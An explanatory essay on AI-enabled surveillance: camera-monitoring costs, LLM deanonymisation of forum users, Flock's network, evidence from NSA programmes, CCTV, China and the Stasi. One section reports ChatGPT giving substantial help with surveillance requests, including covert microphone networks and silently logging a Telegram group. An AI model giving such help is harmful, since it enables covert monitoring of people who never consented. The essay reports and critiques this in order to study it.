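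Software can now do much of the work of surveillance. Speech recognition turns calls into text and language models translate it, so an agency needs fewer linguists. An investigator can search video by typing a description, such as "a man in a red jacket with a dog", instead of replaying a night's footage. Investigators can also use language models to assess whether a forum account, a phone bill and a property record belong to the same person, and to condense years of posts into a page about someone's job, family, health and politics.

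Better analysis can also extract more information from the same recording. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an online essay, points out that a fast and sensitive enough camera can measure a person's heartbeat from slight changes in the colour of their face.

### The price of watching every American camera

In his March 2026 essay, Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to have AI look at every security camera in the United States. He assumed the AI would look at one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million cameras. Each frame uses 1,000 tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and charge for what a model reads, and a fairly good open model costs ten cents per million tokens.

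At that rate a camera produces 3,153,600 frames a year, or about 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to "about 30 billion dollars". China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, according to *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), which by the same method would cost about $189 billion a year to monitor.

The American figure is about $93 per resident, less than the $140 a year that Bostrom thought would make his panopticon affordable. But Bostrom's tags would film continuously and record sound, and his $140 also has to cover equipment and officers. One camera per person at Patel's slow frame rate would cost $315 per person a year in computing alone.

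Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold every year. The research group Epoch AI has since measured a faster fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a more cautious range of five- to tenfold. Applied to the camera bill, these rates give:

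| Date | Fivefold yearly fall | Tenfold (Patel) | 13-fold (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| March 2027 | $6.3 billion | $3.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| March 2028 | $1.3 billion | $315 million | $187 million |
| March 2030 | $50 million | $3.2 million | $1.1 million |

The column with the slowest price fall is probably the safest guide. Epoch AI found that the price of a given ability falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later, and Patel starts with a model that is already cheap. None of the five tests involves watching video. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how far investors are subsidising AI companies' prices, which could make the technology look cheaper than it is. Even so, a fivefold fall would make the computing affordable for a single US state by 2030.

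The estimate covers only the cost of having a model look at the pictures. It leaves out several other things:

- Access to the feeds. The cameras belong to a great many shops, households and public bodies, and some record only to a box in a back room. Someone would have to buy, demand or hack the pictures.
- Transmission. If a frame takes up 100 kilobytes, each camera would send about 315 gigabytes a year, and all of them together about 31.5 billion gigabytes.
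- Storage. Keeping every frame would take the same enormous amount of space. Keeping only a 200-byte note on each would take one five-hundredth as much.
- Writing the notes. Patel counts only the tokens that the model reads. If it wrote 50 tokens about each frame, at four times the price per token, the bill would rise by a fifth.
- Whatever happens between frames. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 130 metres in ten seconds. Looking once a second would raise the first year's bill to $315 billion.
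- Acting on the results, which takes investigators, police officers and courts.

A simple motion detector could reduce these costs by skipping frames in which nothing has changed, which for many cameras would be most of the night. Patel's figure is best read as a rough estimate of what a first pass over all the footage would cost.

### Naming the people behind anonymous accounts

Much of what people say online is public but does not carry their names. A skilled investigator can often work out who wrote it, but this takes hours, so it has rarely been worth doing. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do the same work cheaply.

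So that they could check the answers, the researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They used a model to remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, then gave the remaining text to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. It gave no answer for most of the rest.

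Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification when failed attempts are included. Lermen and colleagues stress that the agent used the same clues a human investigator would notice, and that the difference is the cost.

The agent did less well on other groups. It identified 13 of 25 academics who posted on the discussion site Reddit, and 9 of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice. The researchers also tried it on partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists described how they used AI. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, though the researchers had to judge these matches themselves.

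Web searches are hard to study closely, because nobody can tell how much of the success is due to the search engine. So the researchers also built a system that matches one fixed set of profiles against another. In the main test it started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts:

1. Extract. A model reads each account's posts and writes a short biography from them, including details the user let slip.
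2. Search. Software converts every biography into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar biographies get similar numbers, and picks the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. Verify. A cheap model chooses the likeliest of the 100 or rejects them all. A more capable model then compares the chosen account with the profile.
4. Calibrate. The capable model states how confident it is, and the system drops any match below a chosen threshold.

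A stricter threshold raises precision but lowers recall. Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of findable people it correctly identifies. At 90 per cent precision the system's recall was about 55 per cent, and at 99 per cent precision it was still 45 per cent. An older method, adapted from a 2008 study that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, had a recall of 0.1 per cent at both levels. It works on structured data such as lists of employers and programming languages.

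Most of the gain came from the verification stage. Without it, recall at 99 per cent precision was only 4.4 per cent. In the paper's experiments, recall at 90 per cent precision was up to 68 per cent, compared with almost zero for the best method that did not use a language model.

Identifying someone gets harder as the number of candidate accounts grows, but only slowly. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55 per cent with 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45 per cent with a million accounts and 27 per cent with 100 million, though nobody has tested pools that large.

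How much people write matters more. In another test the researchers tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' posts in the main film forum to their posts in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90 per cent precision the system matched 3 per cent of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a third test they split Reddit users' histories in two, with a year between the halves. The system matched the two halves for a third of the users at 99 per cent precision.

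These results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and may reveal more in ordinary posts than a dissident would. Two halves of one account are also more alike than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data. But a government looking for critics could start with the less careful ones, who assumed that nobody would spend hours identifying them.

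### Help with the engineering

Building a surveillance system also takes labour, and chatbots can do some of it. Between March and May 2026, Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to the public version of ChatGPT, which gave substantial help with 33. It described a facial recognition system for 500 simultaneous camera feeds and a covert network of microphones for a block of flats. It also wrote a program to silently log a Telegram group and rank its most influential members. It helped less often with requests to design systems that would monitor people automatically, doing so in two of seven cases.

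The 60 per cent success rate applies to this set of requests and is weak evidence of how ChatGPT responds in general. Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error against the chatbot, ran each once, and relied on one person to score the answers, though two AI models that scored them separately gave mostly matching scores. Some of the requests could have come from an ordinary security contractor. The success rate also does not show whether the designs would work, or whether the chatbot was more useful than a web search.

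An experienced engineer would gain little from such answers, but a small police force or a poor state might gain more. At least one group has sought such help. Hussain recounts that in February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media.

### Flock's network

Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras operate in 49 states and form one of the largest surveillance networks in the United States. The company says it has more than 120,000 cameras, but Mazurov (2026) reported in *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* that a security researcher had obtained Flock's device records from December 2025 and used them to map more than 170,000.

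The lower figure is probably right. For *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), DeFlock The USA went through the same records and found 123,638 cameras in service. The higher counts included cameras that Flock had only planned or had already removed. DeFlock The USA campaigns against the network, so it had good reason to prefer a higher number. It also found 15,807 working acoustic sensors, which residents may not know about if their council discussed only cameras.

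The network makes about 20 billion scans a month, according to DeFlock The USA's *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026). That is more than 5,000 a day for each camera. If writing down a number plate took five seconds, the same work would take about 167,000 full-time clerks. The network also needs few people to keep it running, and a reported cut in Flock's workforce has not reduced the number of cameras, as DeFlock The USA's *120,000 Plate Readers* (2026) points out.

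A scan is a camera reading a license plate, while a search is an officer looking something up. Figures for searches are less complete, but the logs that EFF obtained covered more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Almost all scans are therefore of drivers no officer has looked up.

Plate reading is old technology, but newer tools let police search in new ways. *Surprise, Surprise* (Chemello, 2026) explains that officers can use Flock's FreeForm search to look for vehicles and people by describing their appearance. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) reports a WIRED investigation which found that police could use another tool, OS Investigate, to search for people by how they move around, without a plate, a name or even a crime. An officer can now start with a pattern of driving and search for people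 who fit it, rather than having to start with a car and look up where it has been.

TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* adds that the system includes an "AI-powered watch list". Corvin's *New Flock AI tool allows cops to search for suspects* (2026) reports that much of this comes from leaked code. Code can show what a tool is built to do, but not how often police use it or how often it picks out the wrong driver.

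Flock's statements about searching for people are hard to reconcile. Its website said the cameras "are not designed to search for people". But in a letter read at a Senate hearing in September 2026, its chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote that it was possible to "search for humans in images taken by Flock cameras". *How do you solve a problem like Flock?* (Crimmins, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that this applies to its other cameras, not its plate readers, and that police cannot search for a "biometric template", such as the measurements of a face.

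Police already use Flock's camera network for minor matters. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 logged searches that officers had labelled as loitering, some for people on foot. When each search took an officer hours of watching video, few departments would have spent that time on loitering.

### What still limits the watchers

Scattered data is still an obstacle, though a shrinking one. No agency can access all of Patel's 100 million cameras from one place, and records held by different companies rarely share a format or an identifier. But language models are good at matching such untidy records, and companies are connecting the sources for their own reasons. Flock sells equipment that adds other makers' cameras to its network, and agencies can buy much of the data they do not collect themselves.

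Cheaper AI weakens encryption less, because a model cannot read messages that an app encrypts all the way from the sender's device to the recipient's. An agency that taps the cable learns who wrote to whom and when, but has no text to summarise. It can still break into a phone, or join a group chat and log it from the inside, as ChatGPT's Telegram program would. These methods take effort for each person or group, so when messages are encrypted, labour still partly limits how many people an agency can watch. That limit would be much weaker if AI could break into the phones too, as Amodei expects of more powerful systems.

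Errors add relatively little to the cost of surveillance. Suppose an agency ran the deanonymisation software on a million accounts and correctly identified half of them at 90 per cent precision. It would also name the wrong person for about 55,000 accounts. Checking each match for an hour would occupy about 280 employees for a year, which a national agency could easily afford. An agency that skipped the checking would save their salaries, and the people it wrongly named would suffer the consequences.

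Cameras would need far more checking. If software flagged only one frame in a million from Patel's cameras, it would still flag 315 million a year. Checking each one for five minutes would occupy about 13,000 people, mostly with false alarms if real offenders are rare. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article made the related point that, for AI in general, the price of a model's answer may be falling fast, but the price of an answer someone can rely on is probably falling much more slowly because it includes retries and human sign-off.

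The last limit is the number of people available to make stops and arrests, but some penalties need no police. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* describes systems that would work like speed cameras for any rule, identifying offenders by their faces and fining them immediately. A government would need hardly any staff to fine its critics this way or stop them from buying train tickets.

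## Does watching everyone make people safer?

A government that can watch everyone still has to pick out the few people who are dangerous. When those people are very rare, even an accurate system mostly flags innocent people.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 330 million people are plotting attacks, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of the plotters but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 990 plotters and flag about 3.3 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 3,300 would be a plotter.

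If an investigator spent one working day on each case, the work would occupy about 13,200 investigators for a year. A second check of the same quality, applied only to the people the first one flagged, changes the picture, provided that the two checks make their mistakes independently:

| Checks passed | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share who are plotters | Investigators needed for a year |
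|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 3.3 million | 0.03% | 13,200 |
| Two | 980 | 33,000 | 3% | 136 |
| Three | 970 | 330 | 75% | 5 |

Better AI matters to this dispute because it could make the second check practical. In the past, a person usually did that check by opening a file, and no agency could open 3.3 million files. A language model could read the messages of all 3.3 million people fairly cheaply, so supporters of mass surveillance can argue that the old objection about false alarms is out of date.

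But this works only if the checks make different mistakes. Any software that reads a novelist's searches will probably flag him if he looks up explosives for a thriller. Suppose 10 per cent of the innocent people flagged by the first check are like him, and every later check flags them too. The second check would then leave about 360,000 innocent people flagged instead of 33,000, and the third would still leave about 330,000. A check based on different information, such as purchases or travel, might clear the novelist, but the agency would have to collect that information too.

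The accuracy of such a detector is also hard to measure. To test whether it catches 99 per cent of plotters, its designers would need hundreds of known plotters, and those might not resemble future ones. Plotters may change their habits once they learn what the software looks for.

Investigators can also reduce false alarms by starting with fewer people. Suppose they look only at 10,000 people who have been in touch with a terrorist group, of whom 100 are plotters. The same detector would flag 99 plotters and 99 innocent people, so half of those flagged would be plotters after a single check. This is the statistical argument for targeted surveillance, but targeting misses any plotter who has no known contacts with the group.

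### The telephone records

The bulk collection of Americans' telephone records is a rare case where outsiders with access to secret files checked whether holding data on everyone had helped. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, published its review in January 2014, after Snowden's leak. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the board's chairman told Congress that members had received classified briefings from the intelligence agencies and watched the NSA demonstrate the system.

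The NSA was collecting nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could search the records only by starting from a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. They could then follow the calls outwards for up to three steps. The NSA hoped to gain speed, five years of call history, and an immediate view of who a suspect's contacts were in contact with.

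After the leak, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism cases in which either this programme or Section 702 had contributed to a success. The board examined all twelve that involved the telephone records. In five, the records had only helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. That can save investigators from chasing false leads, but the board questioned whether it justified collecting everybody's call records. In six more, the records added little or nothing to what the FBI had learned in other ways.

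The remaining case involved Basaaly Moalin, who lived in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a number there was indirectly linked to a Somali number the NSA was tracking because of al-Shabaab, a terrorist group. The FBI had investigated Moalin some years earlier and closed the file. It reopened the case, and in 2013 a court convicted Moalin and three other men of sending money to al-Shabaab. They were not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might well have found the San Diego number anyway, since it was already linked to other open investigations.

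The board knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. Medine told Congress that it had shown "only minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". This is strong evidence, because the agencies had chosen the twelve cases themselves and the board could see the secret details. However, two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of its analysis.

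Officials also argued that the programme could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 11 September 2001 hijackers, who had telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego early in 2000. The board replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American telephone companies who was calling it. The CIA knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa but had not told the FBI.

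The board pointed out that the programme had given no warning of attempts to bomb the New York subway, an airliner on Christmas Day and Times Square. Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire, but these plots were occasions when it was needed.

The NSA collected almost everyone's records but searched them only by starting from phone numbers it already suspected. The review therefore shows that having everyone's records added little once investigators had a suspect, but not whether software could find plotters whom nobody suspected. Both sides tend to overlook this limit.

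### Section 702

The warning about the subway plot came from another programme. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan under Section 702 when someone in the United States emailed him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi learned he was under investigation, abandoned the plot and flew home, where agents arrested him a week later. The telephone records contributed only a phone number for an accomplice whom the FBI already knew about.

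The government makes much larger claims for Section 702. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reports that in 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's secret morning summary, contained Section 702 information from the NSA, as did 24 per cent of the NSA's own intelligence reports. It also says 90 per cent of the synthetic drug disruptions the CIA enabled that year relied on the data in some way. Section 702 has supporters in both parties, and the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) repeats the 63 per cent figure.

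PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) puts Section 702's share of the daily brief at 59 per cent for 2024. It reports that Section 702 information helped stop an attack on a concert in Europe, warn American bases of a threat in October 2023, and bring several hostages home. The report concludes that the United States is safer with the programme than without it.

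The 63 per cent figure shows that analysts use the material constantly. But it includes articles in which the information was only a supporting detail, and it does not show how much the president would have learned from other sources. Many of the articles presumably concern foreign governments, so their value may lie in diplomacy or defence rather than in stopping attacks.

Eddington (2026), in *FISA Reauthorization Fearmongering and Disinformation Kicks Into Overdrive*, counts only one independently corroborated case, the Zazi plot, in which Section 702 helped prevent an attack on American soil in nearly 18 years. He notes that even in that case, British intelligence had reportedly supplied the courier's email address. Eddington writes for the Cato Institute, which favors tighter limits on surveillance, and his count leaves out lives saved abroad, such as those of people at the European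 concert, which he identifies as a Taylor Swift show in Vienna.

He also questions whether the 2026 report is independent. President Trump dismissed three of PCLOB's members in January 2025, leaving only one, and PCLOB acknowledges that its staff wrote the report and that no quorum of members voted on it. A full board conducted the 2014 review of the telephone programme and examined each claimed success to see whether the FBI could have managed without the records. Most of the public examples in the 2026 report are only a few sentences long, so readers cannot check them in the same way.

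Even if all the official claims are true, they mostly support targeted surveillance rather than surveillance of everyone. Under Section 702, an analyst must choose a foreigner abroad who is likely to have information on an approved subject, such as terrorism or weapons proliferation. The agency then collects messages to and from that person's email address or telephone number. There were about 350,000 such targets in 2025, or roughly one person in 23,000 worldwide. PCLOB does not consider Section 702 a "bulk" programme because analysts choose the targets before collection begins. Under the telephone programme, the agency collected nearly everyone's records and analysts chose whom to look up afterwards.

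It is not narrowly targeted either. A target does not have to be suspected of wrongdoing, and a foreign official may qualify simply by knowing something useful.

PCLOB says searches of the database for an American's name helped the FBI disrupt a potentially imminent attack on American infrastructure in 2023, less than a month after the bureau first identified the suspect. This is evidence that the searches can be useful, but weaker evidence that they have to be done without a warrant, since the FBI already had a particular suspect. However, agents often run these searches at the very start of an inquiry, when they may not yet have enough evidence to satisfy a judge.

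The law's lapse in June 2026 has not shown what would happen without the programme, because the existing approvals let collection continue.

### Cameras and crime

Researchers can study street cameras more easily than secret programmes, because they can compare places with cameras to similar places without them. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of such studies. The pooled results of 76 studies show an average fall in crime of 13 per cent, according to Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*.

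The effect of cameras on crime depends heavily on the setting. In car parks with cameras, crime fell by 37 per cent compared with similar places without them, according to a summary of eight studies by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Cameras also reduced crime in residential areas, though by less. The evidence for town centres and other places is more mixed. An earlier version of the review, from 2009, found no clear benefit anywhere except car parks.

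Piza and colleagues found that cameras had larger effects when they were actively monitored than when they were not, and a 2020 follow-up found the largest reductions in crime where security staff ran the cameras, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Surveillance for Crime Prevention* notes that cameras were also more effective when combined with other measures.

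These findings suggest that AI could make cameras more effective, since software can monitor every camera feed all night. But a guard who sees a thief can shout over a loudspeaker or send a colleague, and software will not have the same effect if nobody is nearby to respond to its alerts.

The averages call for caution. The research organisation 3ie, which grades reviews of this kind, gives the one by Piza and colleagues a confidence rating of "low". Cameras can also make crime appear to rise, because they reveal offences that would otherwise go unreported. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) describes 13 camera projects whose benefits varied widely and were sometimes smaller than their costs.

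Even so, this is the best evidence that monitoring people without suspicion can make them safer, though it applies to particular places where crime is fairly common. A car park camera can work without predicting who will become a thief, identifying the other drivers or following them home. It also works partly by deterrence, which would do little against Bostrom's attackers who are ready to die.

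The evidence for licence-plate networks is much weaker. Schneier and Cohn complain that police and the companies selling these tools rely on anecdotes and doubtful figures. They write that Flock treats a match in its database as a solved crime. Police might have found the car anyway, or the match might have led nowhere. A better study would switch on cameras in randomly chosen districts and compare how many crimes police solved there and in the other districts.

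Live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people, also raises the problem of false alarms. Suppose it scans 100,000 people at a railway station, 20 of whom are wanted. If it recognises 18 of them and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 other people, officers will stop 18 wanted people and about 100 innocent ones. Officers can usually clear up a mistaken match by checking identity documents, which is far quicker than investigating a suspected plot. The police might consider this a good result, though the people stopped by mistake might disagree. The number of arrests would not show whether the station had become safer.

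### Secret successes and newer software

The agencies may have stopped attacks that they cannot describe without exposing an informant or a method. Secrecy is not a defence of the telephone programme, because the board saw the classified evidence, but it prevents outsiders from judging the full value of Section 702. Surveillance may also deter some plotters, and attacks that nobody attempts leave no record. But agencies have good reason to publicise their successes and little reason to publicise false alarms or the time investigators spent on them.

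Past failures do not prove that surveillance using today's AI would also fail, because none of these programmes had it when researchers and officials assessed them. The telephone system followed links between numbers, while a language model can read messages, compare them with travel and bank records, and look for plotters whom nobody has reported.

But AI would improve targeted surveillance as well. The government already had important information about al-Mihdhar, but its agencies failed to put it together. Software that matched the CIA's records with the FBI's might have found him without the government collecting anyone else's calls. A fair comparison would therefore assume the same AI for both approaches and measure how many more plots an agency would find by adding data on everyone.

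An agency could begin to test whether bulk data helps find plotters by hiding the records of invented plotters among those of real people. Independent examiners with security clearance could count how many invented plotters the software found with and without the bulk data, and how many innocent people it flagged. They could publish those numbers without revealing how the software worked. The software would probably do worse against real plotters, because the invented ones would behave as their creators expected plotters to.

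## Does surveillance keep rulers in power and silence their critics?

A government looking for its critics can tolerate far more mistakes than one looking for terrorists. The best evidence on whether surveillance helps such a government comes from China. Local governments there acquired the equipment at different times and in different amounts, so researchers can compare them.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

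In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched Chinese government contracts with news reports of local unrest. They found 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition software. One, signed by a city police department in Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system covering at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, using a database of events extracted from news articles by computer.

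Police bought more of the software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between province and county) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the software worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so the places with the most facial recognition may also have the most protests, even if the software prevents some of them. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. They took 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest, allowing for whether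 people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

It did. With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, their main estimate is:

Effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (AI the police had already bought)

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-unit improvement in the weather for protesters raised unrest by 0.92 units. In a prefecture one standard deviation above the average, the same improvement raised unrest by 0.69 units, a quarter less. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect on unrest fell by about half. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference.

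AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against the explanation that prefectures that buy a lot of AI are better run. A prefecture's past unrest did not explain the result either.

The study still has weaknesses. Although the weather is close to random, the purchases are not, and a police force that buys software may also adopt other tactics that the data do not show. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. And if the same police forces were better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would appear to fall when it had not. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not blocked news of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

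They also found that police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying the software, and that more of the recruits worked at desks. This supports the argument that AI can let rulers depend on fewer people, though the drop in hiring falls far short of replacing the police.

### Jailing the few instead of paying the many

People living under a dictatorship tend to hide their opinions, so the ruler cannot easily tell a committed opponent from someone with a mild grievance. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that the ruler therefore has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example with welfare payments and support for farmers. Surveillance that identifies the committed opponents lets the ruler arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

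Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase, completed in 2005, connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher officials) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts received in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

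Xu compared changes in counties after they got a system with changes in other counties over the same years. Counties that completed the first phase early then spent 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the statistical method. Their annual welfare spending was about 31 million yuan lower than expected from the comparison, though it may not have fallen in absolute terms. Counties in the second phase had about 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected.

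Counties with the cameras also arrested more activists. Xu used a US government commission's list of political prisoners, which had 4,531 usable entries for 2006 to 2017. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 more prisoners per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13. That is a large proportional increase, but it means roughly one more known prisoner per county every ten years. The list includes only cases that human rights groups and others heard about, so the real numbers are probably higher.

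The spending figures are weaker evidence of repression, because police and court budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime. The 40 or so prefectures that finished the first phase early had won ministry awards for doing so, so they may have been unusually zealous. The second phase is a better test because the pilot counties were spread fairly evenly across the provinces, earlier arrests did not predict which counties took part, and arrests had followed almost the same trend in both groups before the last wave of cameras.

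By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that critics may have learned to hide. The first explanation would mean that surveillance had broken the opposition, and the second that the government was becoming less able to find it. The data don't show which is correct.

### What the Stasi left behind

East Germany's Stasi relied on people rather than software. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studies how this surveillance affected people after East Germany ceased to exist.

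The Stasi might have sent more informers to places that were already distrustful or poor, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places could be misleading. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. These counties had the same laws but could have different numbers of informers, because each Stasi district office decided how closely to watch its territory, while the central government in East Berlin made almost all other policy. To isolate the effect of the district office's policy, the researchers used the average number of informers in the rest of each district.

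The people in the study were living in East Germany when the Wall fell, and a national survey followed them from 1990 onwards. The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more informers, or about 1.4 more per 1,000 residents. The average was 3.8 per 1,000.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | Down 0.1 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | Down 4.5 percentage points |
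| Share of time spent unemployed | Up 1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | Down 1.6 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | Down 84 euros, or about 5 per cent |

The survey asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, so the damage seems to have lasted well over a decade. The journal version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), also reports lasting losses of trust and income.

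The method assumes that the neighbouring counties were otherwise alike. Records from the 1920s and 1930s support this, since voter turnout, unemployment and self-employment in those years were not related to the later number of informers. However, the difference the study relies on is fairly small. Neighbouring counties differed by about 1.5 informers per 1,000 residents across a district border and by 1.2 within a district. The comparison also cannot show how the Stasi affected East Germany as a whole, because it operated in every county.

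It is also unclear whether AI surveillance would damage trust between citizens in the same way. East Germans learned that a friend might be an informer, but cameras don't give people that reason to distrust their friends. Xu argues that digital surveillance suits modern dictators partly because it needs fewer human agents and is easier to disguise. If so, it might do less harm to trust, which would give rulers one less reason to limit it.

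### Why the Stasi did not save the regime

The Stasi expanded after an uprising in June 1953 that it had failed to foresee. The East German government survived for another 36 years, including a fairly stable period in the 1960s and 1970s. But it also built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop people leaving, and it had Soviet support, so nobody can say how much of its survival was due to the Stasi's informers. Opposition began to grow again in the late 1970s, and the Wall fell in November 1989.

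East Germany's collapse shows that even very dense surveillance is not enough to keep a government in power. Surveillance may still have delayed the collapse, but this can't be tested because there was no East Germany without the Stasi to compare it with.

Xu's account of the ruler's problem suggests one reason the informers could not help at the end. They could identify the government's secret opponents, but by the autumn of 1989 large crowds were marching openly, and the government needed people willing to use force against them. Patel's and Caplan's explanations of the collapse are both about that willingness.

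East Germans from the more heavily watched counties were also less inclined to use the vote they had gained. Surveillance can therefore weaken people's ability to hold a government to account even after the rulers who ordered it have lost power.

### What people stop reading

Citizens of a democracy may also censor themselves if they think someone is watching. This is called a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do. Penney's *Chilling Effects* looked for it by comparing the number of people reading Wikipedia before and after June 2013, when Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of the NSA's online surveillance.

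Penney studied traffic to 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016). Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic fell by nearly 30 per cent once the surveillance was widely known, and fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive.

Page-view counts do not show who stopped reading or why. The decline began immediately after the leaks and was larger for the more sensitive topics, which fits fear of surveillance better than a general loss of interest. Even so, interest in terrorism may have been falling anyway, for instance because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn extra readers to these articles. The decline is reasonable evidence that some people avoided lawful reading, but much weaker evidence that they stopped criticising the government,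 since someone who is nervous about looking up car bombs can still go to a demonstration.

The timing also shows that the chill came from the disclosure. The NSA had been collecting the data for years, but readers who did not know about it had no reason to change their habits. Openness about surveillance may therefore frighten some people into silence, but people cannot challenge a programme they do not know about. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records only after the leaks. Authoritarian governments can use publicity more selectively. Xu suggests that they publicise a few arrests as a warning and hide the rest to avoid revealing how many opponents they have.

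Experiments can separate fear of surveillance from other causes more cleanly. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) used two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents in China to examine how people's reactions depend on how intrusive the surveillance is and whether they realise that the state means to use it for control. Such surveys record only what people say they think or would do, and in China the people most afraid of surveillance may also be the least willing to admit it to a researcher.

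### Recent cases

The clearest case of AI surveillance used against protesters comes from Russia. Moscow's metro introduced facial recognition as a convenient way to pay fares. *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites reports that by 2022 the system had led to the detention of 141 residents for protesting. Past protesters also said that police arrested them before major holidays, when no new protest had begun. Police can do this with a list of past protesters and a camera at the ticket barrier, without software that predicts behavior.

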